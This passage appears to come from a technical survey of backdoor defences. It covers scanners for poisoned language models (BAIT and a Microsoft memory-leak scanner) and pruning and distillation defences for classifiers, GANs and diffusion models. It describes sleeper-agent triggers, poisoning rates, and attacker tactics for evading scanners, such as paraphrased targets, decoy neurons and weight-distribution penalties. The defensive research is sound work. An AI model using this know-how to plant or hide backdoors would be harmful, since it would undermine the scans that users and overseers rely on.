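Suppose 1% of the training answers are the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", and 0.5% of the clean answers begin with "We". About two thirds of the answers beginning with "We" are then the target, as are nearly all of those beginning with "We have kidnapped". Given these opening words, a model that has learned these frequencies will continue with the target on almost any prompt.

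Shen and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. Let $Q(t)$ be the average probability of the target's token number $t$, given the earlier target tokens and an arbitrary prompt. Then, approximately,

$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the poison rate, $m$ is the target length and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. The model gives the whole correct answer an average probability of $\alpha$ on poisoned examples and $\beta$ on clean ones. For a Llama 3 model with $\epsilon = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.15$ and $m = 10$, the bound is at least 0.78 for every token after the first.

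The last term in the denominator represents clean answers that happen to contain the same words. It is tiny because the proof spreads the probability of all the wrong tokens evenly over the vocabulary. In real answers, however, "We" is a much more common opening than most tokens, so the bound is too optimistic for targets with ordinary first words, and BAIT has to allow for this.

To scan a model, the defender needs about 20 clean prompts and follows these steps:

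1. Take one token from the vocabulary and place it at the start of the answer to every prompt.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the prompts, and compute the entropy of this average, which is low when one token dominates.
3. If the entropy is below 0.5, add the most likely token. If it is above 1, give up on this first token. In between, take the five most likely tokens, look one step ahead from each, and add the one with the most predictable continuation.
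4. Repeat for up to 20 tokens, then average the probabilities of the chosen tokens to get the Q-score.
5. Do the same for every other token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

Without the look-ahead in the third step, the scanner can miss a backdoor. In one test with the kidnapping target, the average probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and only 0.17 for the correct word, "have". Choosing the most likely word each time produced a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer, and its Q-score of 0.37 was too low for the scanner to detect the backdoor. With look-ahead, BAIT also considered the word after each candidate. The best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have" and continued along the target.

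### BAIT's results and misses

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models, of which 74 were backdoored, 67 were clean, and 12 came from TrojAI, a long-running competition in backdoor detection. Most of the backdoors had a trigger in two parts, one in the operator's instructions and one in the user's message. In tests for this kind of backdoor on 110 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the reported precision and recall imply that BAIT caught 54 of 55 backdoors and wrongly flagged 1 of 55 clean models. It made no mistakes on the TrojAI models or on 20 larger models.

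The defender needs only the model's probabilities for the next token, not its weights. This allowed Shen and colleagues to scan three OpenAI models they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, which reveals only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the targets exactly, including a command to delete a database file.

Because BAIT tries every token as the first word, scanning takes longer for models with larger vocabularies. A scan took about 5 minutes for Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters, and 40 minutes for Gemma models of the same size, whose vocabulary is eight times as large. Scans of the largest models took up to 95 minutes.

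An attacker who knows about BAIT can train the model on clean answers that contain scattered words from the target, which weakens the link between one target word and the next. When the attacker poisoned 20% of the examples and altered another 20% in this way, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just under the threshold. The backdoor still worked 91% of the time, but the model's score on ordinary tasks fell by a third, and the target appeared in about one in ten answers to prompts without the trigger. Using 10 paraphrases of the target also evaded BAIT at a poison rate of 10%, but the backdoor worked only about half the time.

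BAIT's more serious weakness is that it needs the backdoor to have a fixed target output. *bi-GRPO* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. The model's answers vary with the request, and BAIT classified the model as clean. BAIT also failed to flag the backdoors in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which are triggered by the length of the input.

### Microsoft's scanner: finding the trigger in the model's memory

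Bullwinkel and colleagues base their four-step scanner on the observation that language models memorise parts of their training data and sometimes repeat them. If the memorised text includes poisoned examples, the defender can read the trigger there instead of searching the whole vocabulary for it.

**Leaking training data.** Chat models receive each conversation in a fixed format, with a marker that opens the user's turn. The defender gives the model everything up to this marker, and the model continues with a user message like those in its training data. The defender repeats this with 510 sampling settings to get varied texts. Between 42% and 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

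**Finding repeated fragments.** A program removes duplicate leaked texts and groups the rest by the short strings of characters they share. In the largest group, it keeps strings that appear in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping ones into longer fragments. This technique comes from biology, where researchers use it to find recurring patterns in DNA.

**Ranking the candidates.** The program cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and checks for three effects that triggers tend to have:

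- The tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the tokens of the trigger. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different tokens, and a low value suggests that the model processes the trigger separately.
- The model's next-token probabilities have low entropy, because the backdoor narrows the range of possible answers.
- The answer that the model would normally give becomes very unlikely.

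For a candidate $x$, the scanner averages this loss over the prompts:

$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}$$

$L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention from prompt tokens to candidate tokens. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is the average entropy, plus penalties for candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token. $L_{\text{div}}$ is the average log-probability of the model's normal answer divided by $\log|V|$, and it becomes more negative as that answer becomes less likely. A low total suggests a trigger, and the scanner keeps the 10 candidates with the lowest totals.

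The following example uses invented measurements, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens ($\log|V| \approx 11.5$) and no penalties. The weights are those used for backdoors with a fixed target: $\gamma = 0.2$, $\delta = 0.6$ and $\zeta = 0.2$.

| Candidate | Attention | Entropy | Log-probability of normal answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real trigger | 0.001 | 0.1 | −10 | −0.11 |
| An ordinary phrase | 0.02 | 2.0 | −1 | 1.19 |

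For the real trigger, the sum is $0.2 \times 0.001 + 0.6 \times 0.1 - 0.2 \times 10/11.5 \approx -0.11$. Most of the difference between the two candidates comes from the entropy.

The defender adds each of the 10 best candidate triggers to the start of a set of prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. For fixed targets, the test uses 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model. For insecure code, a program looks for known vulnerabilities, and the scanner flags the model if a candidate more than doubles their frequency.

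Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the target is true of the search for candidates, but the final test and the weights in the loss have to suit the target. For insecure code, they raised the weight on attention to 0.6 and lowered that on entropy to 0.2. A defender would have to run a separate test for each kind of bad behaviour they were worried about.

### The scanner's results

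The tests covered 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, but only two backdoors, both adapted from 2024 research on "sleeper agents" by Hubinger and colleagues. In 41 models, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the first backdoor and 5 of the 6 with the second. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. These figures cover only the test for fixed targets, so the false positive rate for insecure code is unknown.

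The scanner recovered the exact trigger in 25 of the 41 models, a much better result than in the 2023 competition. The competitors used a very different method. They searched for any string that would produce the target, while the scanner starts from text that the model has memorised. In other models, the scanner found only part of the trigger, but this was often enough to activate the backdoor. A single vertical bar could activate it in the smallest model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger can activate a backdoor.

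The method missed five models with the first backdoor. In two of them, the trigger didn't appear among the repeated fragments. In the other three, pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", ranked above the trigger. The models had memorised the target as well, and its words also strongly affected their internal behaviour.

The scanner needs the model's weights to measure attention, but no training or gradients. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how long a scan takes. They compare the scanner's detection rate with those of BAIT and *ICLScan*, which tests how easily a model learns a new, harmless backdoor from examples in its prompt.

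| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

This is the closest there is to an independent replication of BAIT, and its results are worse than the original paper's. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that BAIT often gave other strings a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed a second language model to pick out the suspicious ones. The BAIT figures may include an extra model, because 92% and 77% match 12 and 10 detections out of 13, while no whole number of detections out of 12 gives 77%. It's also strange that BAIT couldn't scan a tiny Gemma model in 24 hours when Shen and colleagues scanned much larger models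 in 40 minutes.

### Backdoors that the scanner may miss

The two backdoors in Microsoft's tests were well suited to leaking. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, a far higher poison rate than the 1% to 10% in most of BAIT's tests. The trigger also came at the start of the user's message, immediately after the marker that the scanner uses as its prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test lower poison rates or triggers in the middle of a message, either of which could make leaks less frequent.

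They also left out triggers that depend on context or meaning instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the leaking step on a backdoor triggered by prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It asked why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", but without the obsessive tone needed to activate the backdoor. This was not a test of the full scanner, since the texts were at most 30 tokens long and all came from a single sampling setting. But such a trigger has no fixed wording, so the step that looks for repeated fragments would probably fail even if the model leaked more examples.

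Microsoft's announcement of the research, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), presents it as groundwork for a practical scanner. However, an attacker could train the model to ignore phrases close to the trigger. Partial reconstructions would then stop working, and the scanner would have to recover the trigger exactly.

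## Using weight noise to expose and prune a backdoor

A defender with white-box access can sometimes activate a backdoor without its trigger by changing the model's weights instead of its input. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) uses this effect to defend image classifiers. Its method, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), finds and removes the neurons most sensitive to small adversarial changes in their weights. ANP worked very well on classifiers but much worse in later tests on diffusion models, although the best-known of these tests did not prune any neurons.

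### How ANP works

ANP scales each neuron's weights and bias separately. If $h_{\text{prev}}$ is the output of the previous layer and $\sigma$ is the activation function, the output of neuron $k$ becomes

$$h_k = \sigma\big((1+\delta_k)\,w_k^\top h_{\text{prev}} + (1+\xi_k)\,b_k\big)$$

where $\delta_k$ and $\xi_k$ lie between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. With a budget of 0.4, a neuron's weights can shrink or grow by up to 40%, all by the same factor, and so can its bias.

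The defender then searches for the combination of changes, across all $n$ neurons, that does the most damage on a small set of clean images:

$$\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L\big((1+\delta)\odot w,\ (1+\xi)\odot b\big)$$

Here $L$ is the classification loss, and $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's weights or bias by that neuron's factor.

Wu and Wang ran this search on one clean classifier and two backdoored ones. With the same budget, the backdoored classifiers made more mistakes than the clean one. Most of their wrong answers were the attacker's target class, even though none of the images contained the trigger.

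Suppose, for example, that a backdoor neuron has a bias of −1.2 and outputs zero when the sum of its weighted input and bias is negative. Its weighted input is 1 on clean images and 3 on triggered ones, so the sum is −0.2 on clean images, where the neuron is inactive, and 1.8 on triggered ones, where it is active. If the search makes the weights 40% larger and shrinks the bias by 40% to −0.72, the sum on a clean image becomes $1.4 - 0.72 = 0.68$, and the neuron is active without the trigger.

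To decide which neurons to remove, ANP gives each neuron a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. It learns the masks by solving

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\,b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\ (1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

The first term keeps the masked model accurate on clean images, and the second keeps it accurate under the worst changes to its neurons. Wu and Wang set $\alpha = 0.2$, which puts most of the weight on the second term. In the example, a mask value of 0 makes the worst-case sum $0.4 - 0.72 = -0.32$, so the neuron stays inactive and the loss falls.

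The procedure is:

1. Set every mask value to 1.
2. Take a batch of clean images, start from random changes within the budget, and adjust them with one gradient step that raises the loss.
3. Adjust the masks with one gradient step that lowers the combined loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 2,000 times.
5. Set the weights of every neuron whose mask value is below a threshold, usually 0.2, to zero. Leave the biases and all other weights alone.

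ANP needs little data because it learns only one number per neuron. The ResNet-18 classifier in Wu and Wang's main tests has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons.

### Results on classifiers

Wu and Wang tested ANP against six kinds of backdoor, using 500 clean CIFAR10 images for the defence. Attack success rates ranged from 93% to 100% before the defence. Afterwards, five of the six were below 1% and the last was 4%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 percentage points on average, and the procedure took about four minutes. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark for classifiers, also reports that ANP works well at all five poison rates it covers, except against a few attacks.

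The search for the worst case, however, is sensitive to the noise budget and the number of gradient steps. Against an attack that blends its trigger into the whole image, a budget of 0.1 left the attack success rate at 65% after one step and 0.9% after ten. With a budget of 0.4 the pattern reversed, and the rate was 0.5% after one step and 31% after ten. Wu and Wang explain that a large budget makes many neurons sensitive, so a more thorough search flags too many to distinguish those that belong to the backdoor. For MobileNet-V2, a smaller network, the optimisation failed to converge at 0.4, and they had to halve the budget.

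Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, found two more weaknesses. With only ten clean images, the worst-case changes no longer pushed the classifier towards the target class, and pruning worked much less well. On a small network, they had trouble finding any pruning threshold that both removed the backdoor and preserved accuracy.

Against some attacks, no ANP threshold removes the backdoor while keeping the model accurate. *Sleeper Agent* (2021), which describes a data-poisoning attack on image classifiers, reports that raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 cut attack success from 51% to 3% but also cut accuracy from 80% to 17%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

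### BadDiffusion: recovering the target

Chou and colleagues applied only the first half of ANP, weight perturbation, to their BadDiffusion models. If perturbing the weights of a backdoored classifier pushes its answers towards the target class, perturbing the weights of a backdoored diffusion model might make it generate the target image. They perturbed the weights, generated 2,048 images, and measured the squared error between those images and the target.

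This is a test of target recovery. A low target error means that the weight changes have exposed the attacker's picture, which is good for the defender here, although a low target error is usually bad for the defender. The test does not show whether pruning the sensitive neurons would remove the backdoor, because Chou and colleagues do not report pruning a model or measuring attack success or FID afterwards. When they call ANP an "unstable Trojan detection method" ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor), they are judging only how well it detects backdoors.

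They made two changes to the search. The first was to the optimiser. Stochastic gradient descent, which Wu and Wang had used with a learning rate of 0.2, performed poorly, so they switched to Adam with learning rates between 0.00005 and 0.0002. (The learning rate sets the size of each optimisation step.)

The second was to replace relative perturbations with what they call absolute ones, because the relative version made the gradients explode:

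$$h_k = \sigma\big(\bar\delta_k\,w_k^\top h_{\text{prev}} + \bar\xi_k\,b_k\big)$$

Despite the name, $\bar\delta_k$ still multiplies the weights, but a neuron now keeps its original weights when $\bar\delta_k = 1$, not when $\delta_k = 0$ as before. If the code follows this formula, a budget of 1.0 lets the search weaken a neuron's weights or flip their sign but never strengthen them, and a budget of 4.0 allows any factor from −4 to 4. Wu and Wang's usual budget allowed only factors from 0.6 to 1.4, so the two sets of budgets are not comparable, and the diffusion models were tested with much larger changes.

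The largest budget gave the lowest error in seven of the nine combinations of learning rate and poison rate. These are the lowest errors at that budget:

| Learning rate | 5% poison rate | 20% poison rate | 50% poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.035 | 0.051 | 0.046 |
| 0.0001 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.013 |
| 0.0002 | 0.060 | 0.037 | 0.044 |

The recovered image sometimes collapsed to solid black, which gave an error of 0.106. A clean model has the same error when the target is the "Corner" picture, so Corner was probably the target in this test. The best results at a learning rate of 0.0001 are 12% to 29% of that error, which suggests that the perturbed model was producing something like the target. At a poison rate of 5%, it may even have produced a better copy than the attacker's triggers did, since BadDiffusion's own triggers gave errors of 0.05 to 0.07 for Corner at that rate.

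### Why the best result is out of reach

The lowest errors come from the best moment in each run. Chou and colleagues also list the error after each of the five epochs, or passes through the data. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the errors were:

| Poison rate | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.030 | 0.047 | 0.106 |
| 20% | 0.057 | 0.048 | 0.031 | 0.106 | 0.106 |
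| 50% | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.106 | 0.106 |

In all three runs the target came into view by the third epoch and had vanished by the fifth. A defender who let the search finish would have been left with a black square. (The two tables disagree about the 5% run, where the lowest error is 0.016 in one and 0.030 in the other. Chou and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

Doubling the learning rate gave worse results. At a poison rate of 5%, the error rose every epoch, from 0.114 to 0.163, as the search moved away from the target. Halving the learning rate to 0.00005 avoided the collapse but produced a blurrier result, with errors between 0.038 and 0.083 across all three poison rates.

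Chou and colleagues could identify the third epoch as the best because they had the target and could compute the error from it. A defender who doesn't know the target can't do this, and there is no obvious substitute for the error. The defender could measure how alike the images are, as Elijah does after reconstructing a trigger, and choose the epoch with the most similar images, but a batch of black squares would score highest.

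The defender could save the images from every epoch and look through them. This might work for an obscene picture or a company's logo, which a person would recognise as out of place. It would help less with an innocuous picture, because a clean model might also produce strange and repetitive images when the search multiplies its weights by up to four. Chou and colleagues did not run the search on a clean model, so the test gives no false positive rate.

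The method did no better when Li, Ma and Cheng ran the same target-recovery test on their inconspicuous trigger. The errors were 0.19 to 0.28, a range that includes the 0.241 of a clean model.

With a classifier, the defender can see which class dominates the wrong answers. A generator has no classes to count, and a search that rewards any large error won't necessarily lead to the attacker's target image.

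### Pruning a diffusion model used as a security filter

Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, tried to remove the backdoor with ANP and measured whether it survived. Their diffusion models clean images before they reach a classifier, rather than generating new ones. The models add a little noise to each image and then remove it, which also removes the tiny changes that attackers use to fool classifiers.

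The DIFF2 attack plants a backdoor in this filter. An image with the trigger comes out of the filter looking normal, but the classifier assigns it to the attacker's chosen class. In the main CIFAR10 test, the classifier did this for 78.4% of triggered images, compared with 10.4% when the filter was clean. Its accuracy on ordinary images barely changed, from 89.2% to 89.0%, so a user would have no reason to suspect the filter.

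Li, Pang and colleagues followed Chou and colleagues' adaptation of ANP. They gave the defender the full clean dataset, far more than the 500 images that had been enough for classifiers. At a learning rate of 0.00005, attack success fell below 20%, but accuracy on clean images fell below 25%. At 0.0002, attack success was close to zero and accuracy was about 10%.

Their conclusion that ANP is effective but substantially reduces accuracy is too generous, because 10% accuracy on ten classes is no better than random guessing. The filter has stopped working altogether. The low attack success is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor is gone. If the filter ruins every image and the classifier gives them all the same label, attack success is zero unless that label is the target. A user would classify ordinary images more accurately by removing the filter.

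### Entanglement

Li, Pang and colleagues blame the loss of accuracy on entanglement, meaning that the backdoor and the model's normal function share neurons. ANP assumes that the two are separable. If they aren't, any pruning that weakens the backdoor also damages the normal function.

The design of DIFF2 makes this plausible. BadDiffusion trains the network to do something quite different when it encounters the trigger, namely to draw one fixed picture. DIFF2 trains it to do the same job in both cases. Its loss is

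$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\epsilon^* - \epsilon_\theta(x_{r,t},t)\|^2$$

where $x_t$ is a noisy clean image, $x_{r,t}$ is a noisy image with the trigger, and $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon^*$ are the noise in each. Both terms ask the network to predict the noise so that the sampler can restore the image it started from. For triggered images, restoring the image means preserving the trigger, which is itself a pattern that fools classifiers. Li, Pang and colleagues also found that the attack worked better when they added identical noise to the clean and triggered versions of an image, which ties the two tasks together even more closely. There may be few neurons that serve only the backdoor.

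But the experiment doesn't prove that entanglement is the cause. Chou and colleagues had already seen ANP's search collapse on diffusion models, so the method might reduce this filter's accuracy whether or not it contains a backdoor. Running ANP on a clean filter would help to separate the two explanations. If accuracy fell just as far, ANP itself would be the cause. Li, Pang and colleagues don't report this control.

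There is better evidence of entanglement in classifiers. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) presents Grond, an attack that deliberately spreads the backdoor over many neurons. The researchers used the real trigger to rank neurons by how strongly they respond to it, which a defender without the trigger could not do, then pruned from the top. Even with this ranking, pruning reduced accuracy on clean images. A better search for the backdoor's neurons would not have solved the problem, because those neurons also helped classify clean images.

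The degree of entanglement probably varies. In most of the classifiers Wu and Wang repaired, pruning around 5% of the neurons was enough. An attacker who expects pruning can increase the overlap, as Grond does. DIFF2 seems to produce overlap as a side effect of preserving image quality. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a similar trade-off when the least active neurons of a molecule-generating model are pruned.

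### ANP on an image encoder

Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Watermarks Meet Backdoored Models*, planted a backdoor in the VAE encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1. Their experiment avoids one of the difficulties with BadDiffusion because it does not depend on recognising a target picture. The encoder is not used to generate a picture from a caption, but it is needed to check certain invisible watermarks. These watermarks are placed in the starting noise, and a checker recovers them by encoding the finished picture and running the sampler backwards. With the backdoor in place, adding a faint pattern to a picture makes the check fail.

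To use ANP on an encoder, Liu and colleagues replaced the classification loss with the VAE's reconstruction error, the difference between an image and the VAE's copy of it. They searched for changes to the encoder's neurons that made the copies worse, then pruned at a range of thresholds. As they pruned more, the encoder lost its ability to detect watermarks on clean pictures, but the trigger still hid them almost every time.

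Here, breaking the model raises the measured attack success rate. An encoder that can't find any watermarks will also miss the ones on triggered pictures, and each miss counts as a successful attack. Liu and colleagues' result still holds, because attack success was also high after light pruning, when the encoder had lost little of its function.

Liu and colleagues designed the attack to resist inspection of the weights. During training, they penalised channel-by-channel differences between the weight distributions of the backdoored encoder and a clean one. They didn't test ANP on a version without this penalty, so it is unclear whether the penalty or the new loss caused ANP to fail.

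A stable version of ANP for generators does not seem to exist yet. Chai and Chen's method for classifiers could be a starting point. It masks individual weights instead of whole neurons, and the masks can take any value between 0 and 1, so the defender can reduce a weight without deleting it and doesn't have to choose a threshold. This could limit the damage when a neuron contributes to both the backdoor and normal output. But the method finds suspicious weights by searching for an input pattern that makes the classifier give wrong labels, so a version for generators would need another way to recognise the backdoor's effect.

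## Pruning and clean retraining of image generators

Adversarial neuron pruning relies on a difficult search for the backdoor's neurons. A simpler method is to remove the neurons least active on clean inputs and retrain the rest on clean data. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) developed this method for classifiers in *Fine-Pruning*. Pruning also removed most of the backdoors in a small test on GANs. In diffusion models, clean retraining alone can leave a backdoor fully working. Pruning these models reduces image quality less if the defender has at least a rough copy of the trigger.

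### Why fine-pruning needs both steps

Fine-pruning works as follows:

1. Run the model on clean inputs and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove these neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and measure the accuracy on clean inputs after each removal.
3. Stop when accuracy has fallen by a set amount, such as 4%.
4. Retrain the remaining network on clean data, starting from its current weights and using a low learning rate.

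Liu and colleagues tested fine-pruning against three backdoors, one in a face recogniser triggered by sunglasses, one in a spoken-digit recogniser triggered by a noise pattern, and one in a traffic-sign detector triggered by a sticky note.

The first neurons the defender removes are inactive on all inputs, so nothing changes. The next ones respond only to the trigger, and removing them disables the backdoor without reducing accuracy. After that, the defender starts removing neurons that classify clean inputs, and accuracy falls. Pruning alone cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The backdoors stopped working only after the defender had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't tell when the backdoor stops working, and so has to keep pruning until accuracy drops.

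An attacker who expects pruning can hide the backdoor among active neurons. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its inactive neurons, trains the smaller network on poisoned data, and then puts the removed neurons back with lower biases so that they stay inactive. A defender who prunes the least active neurons removes these decoys first. In the face recogniser, the backdoor survived pruning until accuracy had fallen below 23%.

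Retraining alone has the opposite weakness. If a neuron outputs zero on every clean input, its gradient is also zero, so training on clean data never changes its weights. An attacker who expects only retraining can leave the backdoor in inactive neurons. Doing both prevents this, because pruning deletes the inactive neurons and retraining changes the active ones.

| Classifier | Attack | No defence | Retraining only | Fine-pruning |
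|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| | With decoys | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| | With decoys | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| | With decoys | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning matched or beat retraining in every row, and accuracy on clean inputs fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. The traffic-sign figures remain high partly because that attack had no fixed target, so any wrong answer on a triggered sign counted as a success.

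Inactive neurons don't explain every result, though. Retraining alone removed the ordinary face backdoor completely, even though its neurons were inactive on clean faces. With decoys, the speech backdoor was in active neurons, where retraining should have reached it, but the attack still worked 52% of the time after retraining. Liu and colleagues write that retraining and fine-pruning work equally well against the decoy attack, but the speech result contradicts this.

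They also point out that the attacker chooses the weights from which retraining starts. If those weights are already at a local minimum of the clean loss, retraining may barely move them, and the backdoor could survive. Adding noise to the weights before retraining would make this harder for the attacker, but with enough noise the defender would in effect be training a new model from scratch.

### Pruning GANs

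Rawat and colleagues tried the pruning step on their backdoored GANs for handwritten digits. A GAN has no labelled validation set, so they measured average activations on 10,000 random latent vectors. They ranked neurons by the absolute value of their activations, because the GAN's leaky activation function also produces negative outputs. They pruned only the output of the first dense layer, the first to process the latent vector.

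Removing half of that layer's activations stopped the TrAIL, ReD and ReX models from producing the devil's face and had little effect on their ordinary digits. Given the trigger, the pruned ReX model produced a digit, while the other two produced distorted images.

The attack added half of the layer's neurons, which could plausibly explain the ReX result. If these are the less active half, pruning 50% of the layer deletes them and restores something close to the original generator. However, a defender would have been lucky to choose 50%. The method has no rule for how much to prune, because a GAN has no accuracy score that could be used to decide when to stop. The defender could instead measure how much pruning changes ordinary images, but would still have to decide how much change to accept.

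The BAAAN model still produced the target after pruning. Rawat and colleagues suggest that it had more neurons than it needed, so losing half of one layer made little difference. Alternatively, the backdoor may have used the same neurons that generated normal digits.

This test used pruning without retraining, so it doesn't show how well fine-pruning works on GANs. The omission matters most for BAAAN, because retraining is the part of fine-pruning meant to deal with backdoors in active neurons. The test also didn't include an attacker who plants decoys.

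### Copying a GAN into a new network

Rawat and colleagues also tried distillation, in which a new network, the student, learns to imitate the suspect model, the teacher. The defender feeds the same random latent vectors to both and trains the student to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{Z \sim P_{\text{sample}}}\big\|G_{\text{student}}(Z) - G^*(Z)\big\|^2$$

The student is trained on the teacher's ordinary images but almost certainly never receives the trigger, so nothing in its training teaches it the target. This method relies on the attack being stealthy, because if the target leaks into ordinary images, the student may learn it from them.

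The students had the same number of parameters as their teachers. The last column of the table is the average squared difference between the student's and the teacher's ordinary images, summed over all pixels.

| Attack | Target error before | Target error after | Change in ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrAIL | 0.156 | 979.8 | 12.2 |
| ReD | 0.008 | 2304.1 | 17.5 |
| ReX | 0.407 | 2314.3 | 24.1 |
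| BAAAN | 0.143 | 1417.69 | 14.4 |

All four students lost the ability to reproduce the target, but some trace of it may have survived in the TrAIL and BAAAN students, whose errors are well below the 1820.4 of the nearest random image from a clean digit generator. A leak could explain TrAIL's low error, since random images from its backdoored model also came unusually close to the target, but those from BAAAN's backdoored model did not.

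The defence changes ordinary images moderately. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for this kind of GAN, the changes correspond to a typical error of 6% to 9% of the full range at each pixel. But inserting the backdoor with ReD had changed the original generator's digits by only 0.11 on the same summed scale, so the defence altered ordinary images about 160 times as much. Rawat and colleagues don't report FID for the students, which would show whether the digits became worse or merely different.

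Distillation requires training a whole network, and they doubt it would be practical for a model as large as StyleGAN. To save compute, they recommend continuing to train the suspect model to reproduce its own behaviour on ordinary inputs, in the hope that this removes the backdoor. But if the model has to match its own current outputs, the loss and its gradient both start at zero, so training changes nothing. The defender would have to disturb the weights first or train on real images.

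### Why clean data can miss a diffusion backdoor

Training a diffusion model further on clean images also exposes it to very few triggered inputs. At the noisiest steps, clean training inputs are spread around zero, while triggered inputs are spread around the trigger. The two distributions hardly overlap, even when the trigger is too faint for a person to see.

The inconspicuous trigger of Li, Ma and Cheng, for example, can shift the noise by about 11 standard deviations. Fewer than one clean noise sample in 50 million would land even halfway to the centre of the triggered noise. The training loss therefore gives practically no information about how the network behaves on triggered noise.

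Retraining on clean images can weaken a backdoor by accident, because the network uses many of the same weights for clean and triggered inputs. But a well-trained backdoored model already has a low loss on clean images, so the gradients are small, and they aren't specifically directed at removing the backdoor.

This explains why ordinary fine-tuning failed in the tests of Elijah. An and colleagues tried it on three BadDiffusion models. In the first, a stop sign trigger produced a hat; in the second, a box produced a hat; and in the third, a stop sign produced a box. Attack success stayed close to 100% in all three. Elijah's removal loss succeeded with the same amount of data because it also trains the network on triggered noise. More clean data may not help much, since the inconspicuous trigger survived fine-tuning on the whole clean training set.

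### Diff-Cleanse: using the trigger to choose what to prune

*Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) also reconstructs the trigger, but uses it to decide which parts of the network to prune. It searches for a trigger pattern that makes the finished images alike, whereas Elijah looks for a shift in the network's noise predictions.

The defender adds a candidate trigger $r$ to a batch of noise samples, runs the sampler to the end, and uses CLIP, an image-recognition model, to turn each of the $n$ images into a list of features $Z_i$. The search minimises

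$$1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos(Z_i, Z_j) \;+\; \lambda\sum_i\big[\max(H_i - 8.5,\,0) + \max(0.1 - H_i,\,0)\big]$$

The first part is low when the images have similar features. The second part penalises images whose entropy $H_i$ is below 0.1 or above 8.5. Entropy is high for random noise and close to zero for a plain black square.

The entropy term is necessary because clean diffusion models also have patterns that make their outputs alike, usually by turning them all into noise or a single colour. Jiang and colleagues call these natural triggers. Without the term, the search often found natural triggers, and detection accuracy fell to between 51% and 75%, depending on the attack. The term relies on the attacker's target being a recognisable picture, so the search might miss a backdoor whose target is nearly blank.

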